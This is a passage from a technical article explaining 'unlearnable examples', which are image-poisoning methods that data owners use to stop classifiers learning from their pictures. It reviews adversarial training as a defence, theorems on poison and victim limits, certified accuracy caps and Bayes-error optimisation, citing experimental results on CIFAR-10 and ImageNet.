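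A simplified model shows why the defence works and why it lowers accuracy. Suppose images belong to two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each image has one strong feature, with an average equal to the label, and 30,000 weak ones, each with an average of 0.01 times the label. All the features have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier combines them and is right 97.7% of the time. The attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.02 towards the opposite class, so that its average becomes −0.01 times the label. A classifier trained on the poisoned data uses the weak features backwards and is right only 15.9% of the time on clean data. In Tao and colleagues' analysis, the best robust linear classifier uses only the strong feature. It avoids the attack, but it is right only 84.1% of the time because it loses the information in the weak features.

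Adversarial training can reduce accuracy much more on harder datasets. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell from 76.13% to 47.91% with adversarial training, even without poisoning.

Liu and colleagues measured the cost at different limits in 2026, using their poison made with a linear classifier:

| Victim's limit | Accuracy, clean training images | Accuracy, poisoned training images |
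|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 88.31% | 78.15% |
| 4/255 | 86.41% | 83.36% |
| 8/255 | 80.59% | 79.25% |
| 16/255 | 60.15% | 58.23% |

The poison's limit was 8/255. A victim who chose the same limit lost 1.3 percentage points of accuracy to the poison and more than ten to the defence itself, compared with the 92.11% that ordinary training reached on clean images. A victim who guessed too high a limit lost far more accuracy. The victim who chose 4/255 did best, even though the theorem doesn't apply to this poison at that limit.

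According to *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025), researchers generally agreed that a poison could hardly harm a model trained adversarially with a limit at least as large as the poison's. EntF, a 2023 method, challenged this view by making images of different classes share features. In tests that Zhu and colleagues ran for their work on detection, adversarial training on EntF images gave only 73.61% accuracy, compared with 81.06% to 85.78% for seven other poisons. Ordinary training on EntF images gave 83.10%. EntF doesn't contradict the inequality, because making the classes overlap can keep the adversarial loss high.

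The inequality doesn't cover blurs and colour shifts that change images by more than the victim's limit, which may help explain why CUDA and Wang and colleagues' DUNE withstand adversarial training better than most poisons.

### When the poison's limit is larger than the victim's

In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu and colleagues prove that a poison can survive adversarial training if its limit is large enough. Let ε now be the victim's limit. The training set has N images with d pixel values each, in C classes. If

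exp(−dε²/8) + exp(−d/50) ≤ 1/(2NC)

then there is a poison with a limit of at most 4ε, using one pattern per class, that makes all the images available to the victim linearly separable. These include every alteration of a poisoned image by up to ε. A linear shortcut therefore remains whichever alterations the victim trains on.

The theorem doesn't prove that the victim's model will use the shortcut or do badly on clean images. Zhu and colleagues infer both from experiments in which networks learn linear patterns first. The theorem's condition is also hard to meet for small pictures. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 images of 3,072 values each in ten classes, the victim's limit ε must be at least 48/255. The theorem then allows a poison of about 193/255, which would ruin the pictures. For 1.28 million ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, ε must be about 9/255 and the poison's limit about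 35/255.

A second theorem in the same paper is more informative for CIFAR-10. If a poison of size ε makes a dataset linearly separable, then for any victim's limit η there is a poison of size ε + η that keeps it separable under adversarial training. With two classes, the attacker can push every pixel value a further η in the direction that a linear classifier associates with the correct label, and the victim's alterations can at most undo this push. The result therefore depends on the difference between the two limits, not their ratio. A random pattern of ±8/255 for each class lets a linear classifier fit 49,963 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, so a poison of about 16/255 should still leave a shortcut when the victim's limit is 8/255. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adversarial training failed at exactly these limits.

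They also varied the victim's limit against error-minimising noise of 8/255, without the usual cropping and mirroring. Accuracy stayed near 10% up to a limit of 2/255, then rose to 18.64% at 3/255, 69.92% at 4/255 and 76.53% at 6/255. It fell to 72.13% at 8/255 as the defence itself reduced accuracy more. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, by Zhu, Miao and colleagues, likewise reports that two robust versions of this noise stop working once the victim's limit exceeds half the poison's. Even when a strong poison exists, a particular poison can be weak. Liu and colleagues' poison was four times as large as the smallest victim limit in their table, and the victim still reached 78.15% accuracy.

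### A cap for the data owner

The victim of a poisoning attack wants a guaranteed limit on the damage that holds for every possible poison. An owner who has already chosen the poison for their images wants a guarantee that no model trained on those images will exceed a certain accuracy on clean ones.

No useful guarantee of this kind exists without restrictions on the victim, because a victim with other data might find the parameters of a good clean model. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) therefore restricts the guarantee to networks near a surrogate, with parameters θ̂, that the owner has trained on the poisoned images. The guarantee covers a network whose parameters are drawn at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every parameter and a centre at most η from θ̂. With probability at least q, the clean accuracy of such a network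 is no higher than the certified cap.

To compute the cap, the owner adds random noise to the surrogate's parameters 1,000 times and measures the clean accuracy of each noisy copy. If the centre were exactly θ̂, the accuracy below which a share q of the copies fall would be enough. To allow for a centre up to η away, the owner uses a higher share:

q′ = Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For q = 0.9, σ = 0.8 and η = 1, q′ is about 0.994, so the cap comes from near the top of the 1,000 accuracies, with an allowance for sampling error. On CIFAR-10 it was 13.72% for the poison that Wang, Xue and colleagues designed, which is error-minimising noise made while the surrogate's parameters vary at random.

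The guarantee doesn't depend on the victim's training method, but only because it leaves training out. A trained network isn't a random draw around somebody else's surrogate. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so with σ = 0.8 a typical draw lies some 2,650 from the centre. Wang, Xue and colleagues took a network poisoned with ordinary error-minimising noise and fine-tuned it on 5–10% of the clean CIFAR-10 training set. They found that this could raise its accuracy from about 10% to nearly 80% with only tiny changes to the parameters, whereas much larger random changes almost never have that effect.

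They argue that real victims still fall within the covered region, because ten ResNet-18 models trained with different random seeds had similar parameters. The differences between pairs of models had a standard deviation of 0.01 per parameter, so the Euclidean distance between two models was about 33. This shows that the models are closer together than typical draws, but it doesn't make the probability q apply to them. A victim with a different architecture isn't covered, since its parameters don't correspond to the surrogate's.

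The cap also depends on how the owner trains the surrogate. For error-minimising noise made by the same method, it was 9.02% with an ordinary surrogate and 15.17% with one trained to tolerate noise in its parameters. The first figure is lower because the ordinary surrogate loses accuracy more easily when noise is added, not because the data are better protected. When Wang, Xue and colleagues compared finished poisons using noise-tolerant surrogates, the caps were 13.43% for their own and 14.33% for ordinary error-minimising noise, a difference of less than one point.

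Experiments are better evidence that their poison works than the cap is. Fine-tuning the poison's surrogate on a fifth of the clean training set, with a limit on how far the parameters could move, raised accuracy only from 10.68% to 12.98%. The same fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the surrogate for error-minimising noise from below 15% to nearly 60%. All these tests added the same pattern to every image in a class, which a program can easily detect.

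### Raising the Bayes error

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, look for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the victim's network. The Bayes error of a distribution is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on it:

E[ 1 − maximum over c of p(c | x) ]

where p(c | x) is the probability that image x belongs to class c. If 70% of the images with a certain appearance are cats and 30% are dogs, the best guess is "cat", and it is wrong 30% of the time.

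Nobody knows the true label probabilities for photographs, so the method estimates them from the training set. For each image x, it takes a weighted average of the labels of all the other images, giving more weight to those whose ResNet-18 features are more similar to those of x. The attacker then changes the images by gradient steps, within a limit of 8/255, to raise the estimated Bayes error. This moves images of different classes closer together in feature space.

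The theorem guarantees that, if the steps are small enough, the estimate for the changed images is no lower than for the originals. It also holds when the owner can change only some of the images. The proof assumes that the estimate's gradient varies smoothly, but taking the maximum over classes creates kinks that violate this assumption. This violation matters little in practice, because an owner can recompute the estimate after each step and keep the best result. On CIFAR-10, the estimate rose from 0.0565 to 0.2453.

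Zhang, Sun and colleagues treat a higher Bayes error as lowering the victim's maximum accuracy, but that maximum applies to changed images, while the outer problem measures accuracy on clean ones. Suppose every clean cat image sits at −1 on a line and every clean dog image at +1. The owner moves 80% of the cats to −0.5 and 20% to +0.5, and does the reverse with the dogs. This raises the Bayes error from 0 to 20%. The best rule for the changed images still labels everything below zero a cat and everything above zero a dog, so it classifies every clean image correctly.

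The measured damage was nevertheless large. A ResNet-18 trained only on the changed images reached 28.12% accuracy on clean ones, and four other types of network reached between 18.14% and 30.54%. When half of the training set was clean, accuracy was 69.68%, compared with 91.16% when training on the clean half alone. The older poisons caused a much smaller loss in mixed training sets, and the Parameter Matching Attack needed three times the pixel limit for its strongest results. Adversarial training on the fully changed set reached 74.5%, compared with the 85.18% that Tao and colleagues obtained with adversarial training on clean images.
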